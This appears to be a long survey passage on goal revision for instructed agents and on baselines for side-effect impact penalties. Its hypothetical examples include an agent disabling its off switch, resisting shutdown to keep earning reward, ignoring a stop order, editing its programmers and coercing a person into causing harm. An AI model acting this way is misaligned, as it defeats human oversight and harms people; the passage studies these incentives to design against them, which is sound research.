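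Cancelling a request restores the futures it removed, except those that later requests also removed. The agent needs only a record of past requests to do this, not an entrenchment ranking. Shapiro and colleagues consider their method simpler than most approaches to belief revision for this reason, though it can only cancel earlier requests, not remove arbitrary goals.

One example is software that schedules meetings. An organiser program asks each participant's personal program to adopt the goal of having its owner attend at a certain time. If the owner already has a meeting at that time, the personal program declines. If any program declines, the organiser cancels its requests to all of them, and the programs that had accepted drop the goal.

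Shapiro and colleagues describe cancelling a request as restoring the goals the agent would have had if the request had never happened, but their formula doesn't always do this. Suppose Ann books a robot for ten o'clock, the robot refuses Bob's request for the same hour, and Ann then cancels. By their description, the robot should now be working for Bob. But under the formula, the agent tests each request against the goals it had when the request arrived, so Bob's request stays refused unless he makes it again. The agent also treats all requesters alike. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that a request from an agent's owner should displace a conflicting one from someone else, but leave this to future work.

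Shapiro and Brewka took up part of that work in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*. Their agent stores every request until someone cancels it, including requests it can't currently satisfy. It then goes through the requests in order of priority, adding each one to its goals if it is compatible with the goals already chosen and with the agent's beliefs. The priorities might favour certain people, or emergencies. Haret and Wallner go through their comparisons in much the same way.

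Storing the requests also lets the agent revise its goals when its beliefs about what is possible change. If it comes to believe that the far side of the room is locked, it drops the goal of moving the box there. If it later learns that the door was only stuck, it can readopt the goal without a new request. Because it checks its goals as a group, it can also detect when several goals are achievable individually but not together.

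### Corrections, cancellations and stop orders

AGM revision is a "newest wins" rule, since Success guarantees that the new item gets in. *Goal Change* is an "oldest wins" rule. They treat three ordinary kinds of instruction very differently:

| Instruction | Newest wins | Oldest wins |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: "the hall, not the kitchen" | The robot takes the box to the hall. | The robot keeps going to the kitchen until the owner cancels the first request. |
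| Cancellation: "never mind the box" | The robot drops the goal, but any order it gave up for the box stays lost. | The robot drops the goal and still has all its earlier orders. |
| Stop order: "stop work for good" | The robot stops, until someone gives it a conflicting instruction. | The robot carries on. |

Newest wins is clearly better for corrections, since people rarely remember to cancel an instruction before replacing it.

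Under AGM, an agent should cancel an instruction by contraction, which removes the old goal without adding its opposite. A robot that instead treats "never mind the box" as a new item, "the box does not move", gains the goal of keeping the box where it is. But contraction can't restore goals the agent has already dropped, because its result is always a subset of the goals the agent had just before it. If the robot dropped the doorway order to accept the box order, cancelling the box order won't bring the doorway order back. An oldest-wins agent avoids this problem because it never dropped the doorway order.

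AGM contraction can also restore too much. Under its Recovery postulate, an agent that removes p and then adds it again gets back everything it had before (K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample about a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. The reader then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source says that she did. Recovery requires the reader to believe in the son and the daughter again, though the source mentioned neither. The same problem arises with goals if a robot's owner asks for tea and biscuits, then for nothing, then for "something after all". A robot that followed Recovery would bring both tea and biscuits.

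An oldest-wins rule is most worrying when someone orders the agent to stop. In *Goal Change*, the agent refuses a request only if the request is incompatible with every future the agent wants. It can accept "stand still for a minute" if it can move the box afterwards. It can't accept "stop work for good" while the box is still on the wrong side of the room, and a bystander can't cancel the owner's request. A newest-wins robot would stop for the bystander, but it would also start again for the next person who told it to.

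Several rules lie between these extremes. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes "screened revision", which Makinson proposed in 1997. The agent has a core of beliefs that it never revises, and it accepts a new item only if the item is consistent with that core. In "credibility-limited revision", the agent accepts only items that it considers credible. A designer could put "stop when anyone presses the red button" in the core, or give it top priority in Shapiro and Brewka's list, so that later instructions can't displace it. But later instructions couldn't correct a mistake in the core either. None of these rules covers an agent that acts in advance to influence which instructions it will receive.

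### Was the old instruction wrong, or has something changed?

In the early 1990s, the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished belief revision from belief update. An agent revises its beliefs when it learns more about a world that has stayed the same, and updates them when the world has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the example of a table holding either a book or a magazine, but not both.

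If someone says that there is a book on the table, the agent should conclude that there is no magazine. If they say instead that they have since put a book there, the agent also learns that there is a book on the table now, but it should not rule out a magazine, which may have been there all along.

Revision and update also calculate the minimal change differently. Suppose the agent starts with two possibilities, "book only" and "magazine only". Revision keeps the possibilities that fit the new information, which leaves "book only". Update changes each possibility separately, just enough to make the new information true. "Book only" stays as it is and "magazine only" becomes "book and magazine", so the agent no longer knows whether there is a magazine. Katsuno and Mendelzon also suggested attaching a time to each sentence, so that "a book was on the table then" and "a book is on the table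 now" are separate items.

A new instruction can call for either revision or update. Suppose the owner told the robot to put ten boxes in the kitchen, and after three boxes she says "put them in the hall". If the robot misheard her the first time, it was wrong all along about what she wanted, so it should revise and also move the three boxes from the kitchen to the hall. If she changed her mind because the kitchen is filling up, her first instruction was correct when she gave it, so the robot should update and can leave the three boxes where they are. Her words are the same in both cases, so the robot has to work out which she meant or ask.

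Most new instructions are probably closer to updates, because asking for something usually makes it the thing to do. *Goal Change* partly fits this view, since it treats a request as an event that changes what the agent wants from then on. But it treats a cancellation as if the request had never happened, which is closer to revising the past. Lawyers face a similar choice between repealing a rule from today and annulling it from the day it was passed, which is why Governatori and Rotolo needed to represent time.

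### Does AGM minimise change?

People often describe AGM as a theory of minimal change. Rott (2000) attacks this description in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*. He distinguishes two versions of the minimal-change principle and calls both dogmas. According to the first, an agent that accepts new information should change its previous beliefs as little as possible. According to the second, an agent that can make the change in several ways should give up its least entrenched beliefs.

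The AGM postulates for revision permit enormous losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that satisfies them and adds any new item that fits with its beliefs. When a new item contradicts its beliefs, the agent discards everything except the new item and its consequences. A robot built this way would forget that it has to recharge when it received the request to block the doorway.

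Making the losses as small as possible leads to a different absurdity. Suppose a robot believes that the vase is not in the hall and has no opinion about whether the cat is asleep. Because K contains everything that follows from its members, it includes two further sentences:

- The vase is not in the hall, or the cat is asleep.
- The vase is not in the hall, or the cat is awake.

The robot now learns that the vase is in the hall, so it has to give up its belief that the vase is not there. It can't keep both "the vase is not in the hall or the cat is asleep" and "the vase is not in the hall or the cat is awake", because together they imply the old belief. But to lose as little as possible, it has to keep one of them. When it adds the new fact, it will conclude that the cat is asleep or that the cat is awake, depending on which sentence it kept. The same argument applies to any question on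 which it had no opinion, so one correction gives it an opinion about everything. AGM usually avoids this by keeping only what several remainders (the largest subsets of the robot's beliefs that don't imply the old belief) have in common, which means giving up more than necessary.

It is not even clear what counts as a smaller change. Suppose one robot accepts that the vase is in the hall and still believes that the plants need water, while a forgetful robot accepts the new fact and drops its belief about the plants. Although the first robot seems to have changed less, it has also added the belief "the vase is in the hall and the plants need water", which the forgetful robot has not. Each robot's beliefs therefore differ from the old set in a way that the other's do not. Whenever the new item contradicts a consistent set, this is true of any two consistent results that accept it. *Minimal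 Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte, 2001) defines a minimal change by Pareto-optimality, under which one option beats another only if it is better in some respect and worse in none. For sets that contain all their consequences, Schulte derives weaker constraints than AGM's.

The version about entrenchment has a problem too. An agent that took the ranking literally and gave up p would also give up everything no more entrenched than p. Logicians have studied this rule under the name "severe withdrawal". The Encyclopedia's example is a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. These beliefs are unrelated, but one of them is at most as entrenched as the other, so under severe withdrawal she would lose that one if she gave up the other.

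One reply is to count only the beliefs that the agent holds in their own right, which logicians call a belief base. "The plants need water" is in the base, but "the vase is in the hall and the plants need water" is only a consequence, so the forgetful robot has clearly lost more. Contraction on a base also avoids Recovery, but the result depends on how the base is written. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's base contains the belief about the party and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to. Goals have bases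 as well. One robot may keep a doorway clear because it was told to, and another because people use the door. If people stop using the door, the two robots will act differently.

Another reply is to add a requirement of relevance. Rohit Parikh proposed dividing the agent's beliefs into parts that share no vocabulary and letting a new item change only the parts it concerns. A request about a doorway then cannot change the order to recharge. This requirement is compatible with the AGM postulates, so it can be added to them.

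A third reply is that AGM does minimise distance between possible worlds. In Adam Grove's model, the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs lie at the centre of a series of spheres, with less similar worlds further out. The revised beliefs describe the closest worlds in which the new item is true. The forgetful robot also follows this rule, because it treats all worlds outside the centre as equally distant. So how well the rule works depends on how the robot measures distance.

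Doyle (1990) argues in *Rational Belief Revision* that Gärdenfors's standards for a correct revision are unnecessarily strong, and proposes an economic standard of rationality based on preferences. On that view, a small change is good only if the agent, or its designer, has a reason to prefer it.

### The Yale shooting problem

Minimal change can also mislead an agent that is predicting the effects of its actions. To plan, an agent needs to know what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Moving a box doesn't alter the colour of the walls, the date or the owner's name, but listing everything that each action leaves unchanged would be tedious. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem in 1969. An attractive solution is to assume that everything stays the same unless something changes it, and to accept the sequence of events with the fewest changes.

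In the mid-1980s, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, two computer scientists at Yale, found a simple case in which this fails. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then fires it at Fred. The program knows that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. Two stories fit what it knows:

- The gun stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills Fred. After the loading, one thing changes: Fred dies.
- The gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives. After the loading, one thing changes: the gun becomes unloaded.

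The first story is obviously right, but each contains one change, so the program can't rule out the second. If we add that firing a loaded gun empties it, the first story contains two changes and the second still contains one, so choosing the story with fewer changes gives the wrong answer.

Yoav Shoham, who later worked with Doyle and Wellman on the logic of desire, suggested preferring stories in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, since nothing changes during the wait. But if someone parks a car in the evening and finds it gone in the morning, the rule strangely implies that the thief came at the last possible moment.

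Raymond Reiter's solution, which Shapiro and colleagues use, replaces counting changes with a rule for each fact. The designer lists in that rule every action that can change the fact. A gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was already loaded and the action was neither firing nor unloading it. Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. *Goal Change* treats goals the same way. Only requests and cancellations change what the agent wants, and Shapiro and colleagues prove that the agent keeps a goal after any action except a cancellation, as long as it knows the action doesn't make the goal false.

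This approach works well for goals because few kinds of events should change them. For the rest of the world, it requires the designer to list the causes of every change that matters. Minimal change appealed to people partly because it seemed to make such lists unnecessary.

### Several instructions in a row

The AGM postulates describe a single revision. An agent that receives repeated instructions also needs a rule for revising goals it has already revised. The order of the instructions can then affect the outcome, even when the instructions are compatible.

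This example of Haret and Wallner's procedure starts again with tasks 1, 2, 3, 4. It uses one of the rankings they suggest, in which earlier comparisons in the list rank higher. The owner gives two instructions, "3 before 1" and "2 before 1".

| How the instructions arrive | Steps | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| "3 before 1", then "2 before 1" | 3, 1, 2, 4, then 3, 2, 1, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 4 |
| "2 before 1", then "3 before 1" | 2, 1, 3, 4, then 2, 3, 1, 4 | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
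| both at once | | 2, 3, 1, 4 |

All three results satisfy both instructions, but the first loses "2 before 3", which neither instruction contradicted. The robot gave up "2 before 3" to keep "1 before 2", then had to give up "1 before 2" as well. Each change was small, but the total change was larger than necessary.

Repeating the procedure also raises a technical problem, because it must start from a complete ranking and a tie between comparisons can leave some tasks unranked in the result. Haret and Wallner can avoid this by forbidding ties. Even then, each new order needs its own ranking of comparisons, and their postulates don't specify how that ranking should relate to the previous one.

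In 1997, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four extra postulates for successive belief revisions. Under one of them, if q contradicts p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q. Applied to instructions, this means a correction removes the effects of the instruction it contradicts. If the owner says "put the box on the far side" and then "no, leave it by the window", the robot should end up as if it had heard only the second instruction. It therefore gets back the doorway order it gave up for the first instruction, which simply cancelling that instruction would not achieve. To do this, the robot has to remember more than its current goals, because the doorway order is no longer among them.

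These postulates still allow some poor behaviour. Jin and Thielscher point out in *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised* that an agent can satisfy both AGM and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates while cancelling everything it has recently learned as soon as a new fact contradicts one of its beliefs. A robot that did this might accept several new errands and lose all of them when a later request conflicts with one standing order. Jin and Thielscher add a further postulate to prevent this. Liberatore (2025) raises a different concern in *Iterated belief revision*, that postulates describe what a revision must do and neglect what it can do, such as whether a series of revisions can reach every possible state of belief. The corresponding question for instructions is whether an owner can always get the agent to adopt the goals she wants by giving it enough instructions. She can't do this with a *Goal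 Change* agent if someone else's request blocks those goals.

Shapiro and Brewka's agent largely avoids the dependence on order because it recomputes its goals from all the requests still in force. A request that it couldn't satisfy earlier can therefore become a goal later. But sometimes the agent needs to know the order in which requests arrived. If the owner says "the kitchen" and then corrects it to "the hall", both requests are still in force, and their priorities may be equal. Unless the designer gives more weight to newer requests from the same person, the agent has no reason to prefer the correction.

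## Choosing what to compare the world with

Rules for revising goals do not protect a vase that no goal mentions. Protecting it requires an impact penalty, β × *d*(*s*; *b*), which grows with the distance *d* between the current state *s* and a chosen baseline *b*. The room's starting state is a good enough baseline when only the agent moves anything. When people, wind or machinery also change things, a badly chosen baseline can lead the agent to take food away from a diner or destroy something it has just rescued.

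Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared three baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2019), which can all be written in one notation. Let *s*ₜ be the state after t steps. Let *s*ₜ⁽ʲ⁾ be the state at step t if the agent had acted as it did for the first j steps and then taken only the null action, which stands for doing nothing.

### The starting state

The simplest baseline is *b* = *s*₀, the state of the world when the agent began.

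Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a toy restaurant. A conveyor belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, carrying a dish of sushi towards a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets its reward by reaching a goal square. It can take either of two equally short routes, but on one of them it pushes the sushi off the belt.

An agent with no penalty for changes has no reason to interfere with the customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as a change, so the agent takes the route that pushes the dish off the belt, and the customer doesn't get to eat it. Preventing changes that other people or natural processes would have caused is called interference. Under this baseline, the movement of a clock's hands would also count as a change.

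Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later defined interference formally in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). An agent has an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed and only the penalty left, some policy (a rule for choosing actions) does better than the baseline policy of doing nothing. In symbols, *W*_π(*s*₀) > *W*_π′(*s*₀) for some policy π, where π′ is the baseline policy and *W* is the discounted total that a policy collects without the task reward. In the restaurant example, the agent would take the sushi even if it had no errand.

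### The world in which the agent never acted

The inaction baseline is *b* = *s*ₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting her eat it. An agent with no task also passes the interference test, because doing nothing keeps the actual state identical to the baseline.

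Chance complicates the comparison. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should let the vase fall in those cases and avoid breaking it in the other 90%, so it has to compare the world with what would have happened this time, not with an average of all possible outcomes. A simulation can replay the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues had no clear way to do this in the real world.

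The inaction baseline also leads to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its own work. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The agent removes the vase, collects the reward, and puts it back on the belt to break.

For example, suppose the reward is 10, β is 0.5, and *d* is 1 when the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. The agent loses β*d* at each of 20 steps, and without its help the vase breaks at step 3. If the agent keeps the vase safe, the two worlds differ for 18 steps and it ends with 10 − 9 = 1. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 6, the worlds differ for only three steps and it ends with 10 − 1.5 = 8.5.

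The same incentive can defeat the purpose of a much larger task. In an example on Arbital, an AI has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. After curing it, the AI acts to keep Earth's annual death statistics constant, because a fall in deaths is a large departure from the world in which it did nothing. A comment on *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a forum post by the researcher Alexander Turner, describes an AI that deflects an asteroid. Everything people do afterwards differs from the baseline, in which the asteroid hit, so the AI has a reason to counteract what they do.

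The inaction baseline does not remove interference entirely either. People react to what an agent does, and their reactions also move the world away from the baseline. In another of Arbital's cases, the AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had performed the null action. The formal test does not detect this incentive because it covers only an agent with no task, and the incentive appears only once the agent has done something for people to react to.

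The meaning of "never acted" is also unclear. In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, nobody ever switched the AI on. This differs from a world in which the AI is running but does nothing, because its presence alone can have effects. The discussion of Turner's post raises another difficulty. If people build an AI that does nothing, they will probably conclude that the design has failed and try another one, so the baseline might contain a different AI with effects of its own.

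### Comparing one action at a time

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to prevent offsetting. This baseline is *b* = *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

This removes the incentive to take the sushi, because the belt keeps moving whether or not the agent acts. It also removes the incentive to put the vase back, because the rule penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. After the agent takes the vase off the belt, the next comparison starts with the vase already off, so leaving it there adds no penalty and putting it back would count as a new change.

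Turner and colleagues also pointed out that each baseline makes a different assumption about what is worth preserving. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world is already well arranged for what the designers really want. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well if the agent leaves them alone. The stepwise baseline assumes that these processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people do when they walk round a box a robot has left in a corridor.

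Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the original reasons: it doesn't penalize an agent repeatedly for one action, or at all for doing nothing.

### Delayed effects and inaction rollouts

Comparing the worlds with and without an action immediately after the agent takes it misses harm that happens later. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole in both worlds. When the vase breaks, the comparison starts from a world in which it was already on the belt, so it breaks in both, and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

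The remedy is an inaction rollout, in which the agent uses a model of its surroundings to simulate both worlds and compares them at a later time. In one world it takes the action and then does nothing, while in the other it starts doing nothing one step earlier, so it never takes the action. After k more steps, the two states are *s*ₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾ and *s*ₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, respectively.

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare them at every later step and take a weighted average. In its simplest form, the penalty becomes

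β × (1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ *d*(*s*ₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁾; *s*ₜ₊ₖ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The weights add up to 1, and later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9 and *d* counts only broken vases, putting a vase on the belt costs 0.81β if it breaks two steps later and about 0.12β if it breaks twenty steps later. A slow disaster can therefore look cheap unless γ is close to 1.

A shutdown example from *Conservative Agency* shows how much an immediate comparison can leave out. An agent will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose *d* measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to stay switched on, with each step of running worth 1. With γ = 0.996, this ability is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch at once. If the agent waits one step, the ability is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The immediate difference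 is therefore only 1. If the agent instead simulates both worlds past the deadline, it is running in one and off in the other, and the difference is 250.

Rollouts are only as accurate as the agent's model. A comment on Turner's post gives the example of a vase factory where a conveyor belt carries each vase to the next stage of manufacture. The agent has to know whether it is beside that belt or one that ends in a drop.

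### An open door

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues described another fault in the stepwise baseline, which remains even if the rollout is perfect. For example, an agent going to a shop must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors, so the agent ought to close the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout correctly predicts a broken vase, so the agent incurs the penalty even if it closes the door a moment later. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so walking away is no worse than the baseline.

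In the table below, *d* is 1 whenever the vase ends up whole in one world and broken in the other, except in the second row, where *d* is 1 only if the vase ends up broken because of the agent's action. The table leaves out the discounting inside the rollouts.

| Baseline | Penalty if the agent leaves the door open | Penalty if it closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, any difference counts | β | 2β |
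| Stepwise, only damage counts | β | β |
| Inaction from the start | β at every step after the vase breaks | 0 |

In the first row, saving the vase counts as a second change. In the second, closing the door adds no penalty, but it takes time and brings no benefit, so the agent still leaves the door open. Only the inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door.

This example changed Krakovna's mind. She and her colleagues recommended the stepwise baseline in 2019 but switched to the inaction baseline in 2020, and on AXRP in 2021 she said she no longer considered the stepwise version a good idea.

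### A car entering a bend

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. For a self-driving car about to enter a bend, doing nothing means holding the wheel straight and crashing. Naiff and Goel generalise this problem to any task where sudden interruption is harmful.

Under the stepwise baseline, the car compares each turn of the wheel with not turning it, which on a bend means a crash. If every difference counts, steering safely round the bend incurs a very large penalty. If only damage counts, steering incurs no penalty, but neither does crashing, and scraping a parked car on the way round would count as an improvement on the crash. Comparing with inaction from the start of the journey is safer, because an inactive car would have stayed parked. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*,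 point out that this also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, even if that is bad. They argue that the agent doesn't cause these default outcomes, so they shouldn't count as its side effects. This is reasonable for the sushi, which would have disappeared without the agent. It doesn't fit the car under the stepwise baseline, where doing nothing is dangerous because the agent drove the car to the bend.

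Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe policy for each task, such as slowing down and pulling over for a car, but note that this can take a long time and is not always feasible. Another option is to hand control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can delegate to a human at every step, and the reference point is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. Kosoy's proposal sets a standard for performance rather than impact, but an impact penalty could use the same comparison. This would require a person who is available and able to take control in time.

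### Useful and harmful offsetting

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting, but only putting the vase back is a mistake. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two by asking whether the effect being undone was part of the objective. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects of opening it. It should not put the vase back, because saving the vase was the reason it took it off the belt. The inaction baseline creates an incentive for both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline removes it for both.

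They propose keeping the inaction baseline and improving the reward. The agent should receive a reward at every step the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Suppose this reward is 1 per step in the earlier example. After step 3, the agent gains 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for each step with a whole vase and nothing for each step with a broken one, so it keeps the vase.

Krakovna told AXRP that the single reward was poorly designed anyway. In her first version of the vase world, the agent kept putting the vase on the belt and taking it off to collect the reward again. She thinks the reward should specify what completing the task means, and the penalty should cover what the agent should not do.

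Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- The finished state may have harmful side effects of its own. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore them.
- Many tasks have no finished state. The agent earns its reward a little at a time as it works.
- If the agent keeps earning a reward after it has finished, it has a reason to prevent people from shutting it down.

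AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, added that people want a cure for cancer because of what patients will do with the extra years. Nobody could list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and said the designer could instead reset the baseline when the agent completes the task, though she called this "a bit hacky". A lower death rate would then be part of what the agent preserves. But in another of Filan's examples, an agent builds a nuclear power station that causes pollution, which the agent should clean up. If the baseline resets as soon as the station is running, the pollution becomes part of the baseline. Separating a task's welcome consequences from its unwelcome ones requires some knowledge of what people want, which no choice of baseline provides.

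Naiff and Goel suggest limiting the comparison to a window of time. The agent plans its next τ steps together and compares the result with doing nothing for those τ steps. If the trip through the front door fits inside the window, the agent has a reason to close the door. It has no reason to reverse something it did months ago. Such a reversal could be much more harmful, because people may have made decisions that depend on the change. The agent can still undo its own useful work within the window, and it misses effects that arrive after the window ends. Naiff and Goel think undesirable offsetting over a short period may not be too bad. That seems right if someone can still take the vase off the belt, but not if the vase has already broken.

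### A second instruction halfway through the first

People often interrupt tasks. The papers that define these baselines do not discuss interruptions, so the answers here are inferences from the definitions.

In the earlier speaker example, the owner wants two stereo speakers in another room, but would rather leave both in the old room than split the pair. The robot has carried the left speaker across when she says, "Leave that and let the plumber in." The robot lets the plumber in and then has nothing else to do. Suppose *d* counts the speakers that are not in their baseline room, and that the owner may carry the right speaker across herself.

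| Baseline | What the robot does with the left speaker | What it does if the owner moves the right speaker |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start of the first task | carries it back | carries both back |
| Inaction since the start of the first task | depends on what she would have done without the robot's help | depends on the same prediction |
| Stepwise | leaves it | leaves both |
| Starting state, reset at the second instruction | leaves it | carries the right one back |
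| Inaction, reset at the second instruction | leaves it | leaves both |

Under the inaction baseline, what the robot does depends on what the user would have done if it had ignored her first request. If she would have given up on the idea, both speakers are in the old room in the baseline, so the robot carries the left speaker back. If she would have moved them herself, both are in the new room, so the robot moves the right speaker too, finishing a job she has told it to leave.

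The reset starting state gives an especially bad result. The robot tries to preserve a pair that it split by accident, so when the owner tries to finish the job herself, the robot undoes her work.

If she has changed her mind about the speakers, the robot should carry the left one back. She would then have her second choice instead of a split pair. Neither the stepwise baseline nor resetting the baseline at the second instruction gives the robot a reason to do this. Krakovna's suggestion of resetting only when a task is complete works better here, because the robot never completed the first task and so the old baseline still applies.

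But the same rule would be wasteful if the first task had been to put ten boxes in the kitchen and the robot had delivered three. A robot that compares the kitchen with its starting state would carry all three out again, even though they may be useful where they are. None of the baselines contains information about whether half-finished work is worth keeping or undoing.

If she had said "let the plumber in first", her original request would still stand. The reward for moving the speakers would give the robot a reason to come back and finish, as long as it outweighed the penalty. The robot has to use its rules for revising goals to determine whether the request still stands before it can decide what to do with the speaker.

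### Who is responsible for other people's actions?

Turner calls an agent "clingy" if it limits its own effects and also stops people from having effects. He argues that designers can avoid this only by making assumptions about who is responsible for what people do.

In his example, a machine pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. The person could not have broken it in that spot if the machine had left it alone, so the inaction baseline counts the broken vase as an effect of the machine. A machine that is held responsible for everything people do in response to it has a reason to control what they do.

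In Turner's alternative, the machine simulates at each step what would happen if it stopped immediately and what would happen if it took one more action in its plan and then stopped. It counts an effect only if the extra action causes it and the effect would also occur if the machine completed the plan. For example, if the plan is to push a vase off a table and catch it, stopping after the push would break the vase, but completing the plan wouldn't, so the push has no side effect.

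Turner claimed that this method penalizes the machine for its own effects but not for the person's. The machine can then avoid the penalty by getting the person to do its work, for example by threatening her until she breaks the vase. He concluded that impact measures lie on a continuum. At one end, the machine is held responsible for everything and has an incentive to take away people's freedom to act. At the other, it isn't held responsible for what people do, which is safe only if nobody can manipulate or coerce them. He asked how a designer could distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who simply decides to break it, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

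The discussion under *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* includes an objection to the first half of this argument. Freezing people in place would itself be an enormous effect, so a machine held responsible for their reactions might try to influence them as little as possible. One reply is that nobody knows how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without also creating a strong incentive for offsetting.

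The same critic accepts that manipulation is a danger but describes the trade-off differently. The stepwise comparison probably prevents offsetting and allows manipulation, while the inaction baseline does the reverse, so some combination of the two might avoid both problems. The critic's comment includes no method for combining them. One difficulty for any combination is that, in the door example, an agent that never offsets its own effects will leave the door open.

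Turner ended his post more pessimistic than before about finding a concise solution that avoids difficult value judgements, though he had not worked on the problem for long. He guessed that a better method might use something like the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a joint result among the people who produced it according to what each contributed.

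## Counting changed features, and deciding which features count

To compute the penalty, the designer has to measure how far the actual world is from the chosen baseline. The most direct way is to describe both worlds with the same list of features and measure how much the values of those features differ.

### Adding up the differences

A feature, written φ, assigns a number to each state of the world. One feature might be the box's position in metres, and another might be 1 when the vase is whole and 0 when it is broken. With N features, the state *s* becomes a row of numbers, Φ(*s*) = (φ₁(*s*), …, φ_N(*s*)). There are two common ways to measure how far this row is from the baseline's:

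- the sum of the differences, *d*(*s*; *b*) = Σ |φᵢ(*s*) − φᵢ(*b*)|
- the largest difference, *d*(*s*; *b*) = maxᵢ |φᵢ(*s*) − φᵢ(*b*)|

Naiff and Goel use the largest difference in their illustration, and take an average when chance affects the two states.

Suppose the robot moves the box three metres and breaks the vase. The sum of the differences is 3 + 1 = 4, so the vase accounts for a quarter of the penalty. If the designer records positions in millimetres, the sum is 3,001 and the vase accounts for almost none of it. If the penalty is instead the largest single difference, with positions in metres, it is 3 whether or not the vase breaks, so breaking the vase adds nothing. Giving each feature a weight would correct this, but then the designer has to decide how many metres of box-moving are as bad as one broken vase.

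Naiff and Goel also describe a variant by Charlie Griffin and others, in which the agent is penalized only for changes in the distance. If *d*ₜ is the distance at step t, the penalty for the next step is γ*d*ₜ₊₁ − *d*ₜ. Over T steps, with the usual discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the total is γᵀ*d*_T − *d*₀. Since *d*₀ is normally 0, only the final distance counts. With γ = 0.9, opening a door adds a penalty of 0.9, and closing it on the next step cancels that penalty. The drawback is that temporary harm adds nothing to the total. If the features record only where people and objects are, the agent could lock someone in a cupboard all afternoon without a net penalty, provided it let them out before the end.

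### Counting the facts a plan changes

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues count changed facts instead of measuring distances. Their planning programs describe a state as a set of true statements, such as "the vase is whole". Each action adds some statements to the set and deletes others. A changed statement counts as a side effect if the change isn't part of the goal, and the best plan reaches the goal with the fewest side effects.

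This removes two difficulties from the box example. The robot is no longer penalized for moving the box, because the goal mentions the box. We also don't have to choose a weight β, because only plans that reach the goal are considered. Comparing with the starting state is harmless here, since these programs assume that only the agent changes anything.

An ordinary planner can find such a plan if, after reaching the goal, it has to check every fact that isn't part of the goal. Checking off an unchanged fact adds no penalty, while recording a changed one adds a penalty of 1. The plan with the lowest total penalty is then the one that changes the fewest facts.

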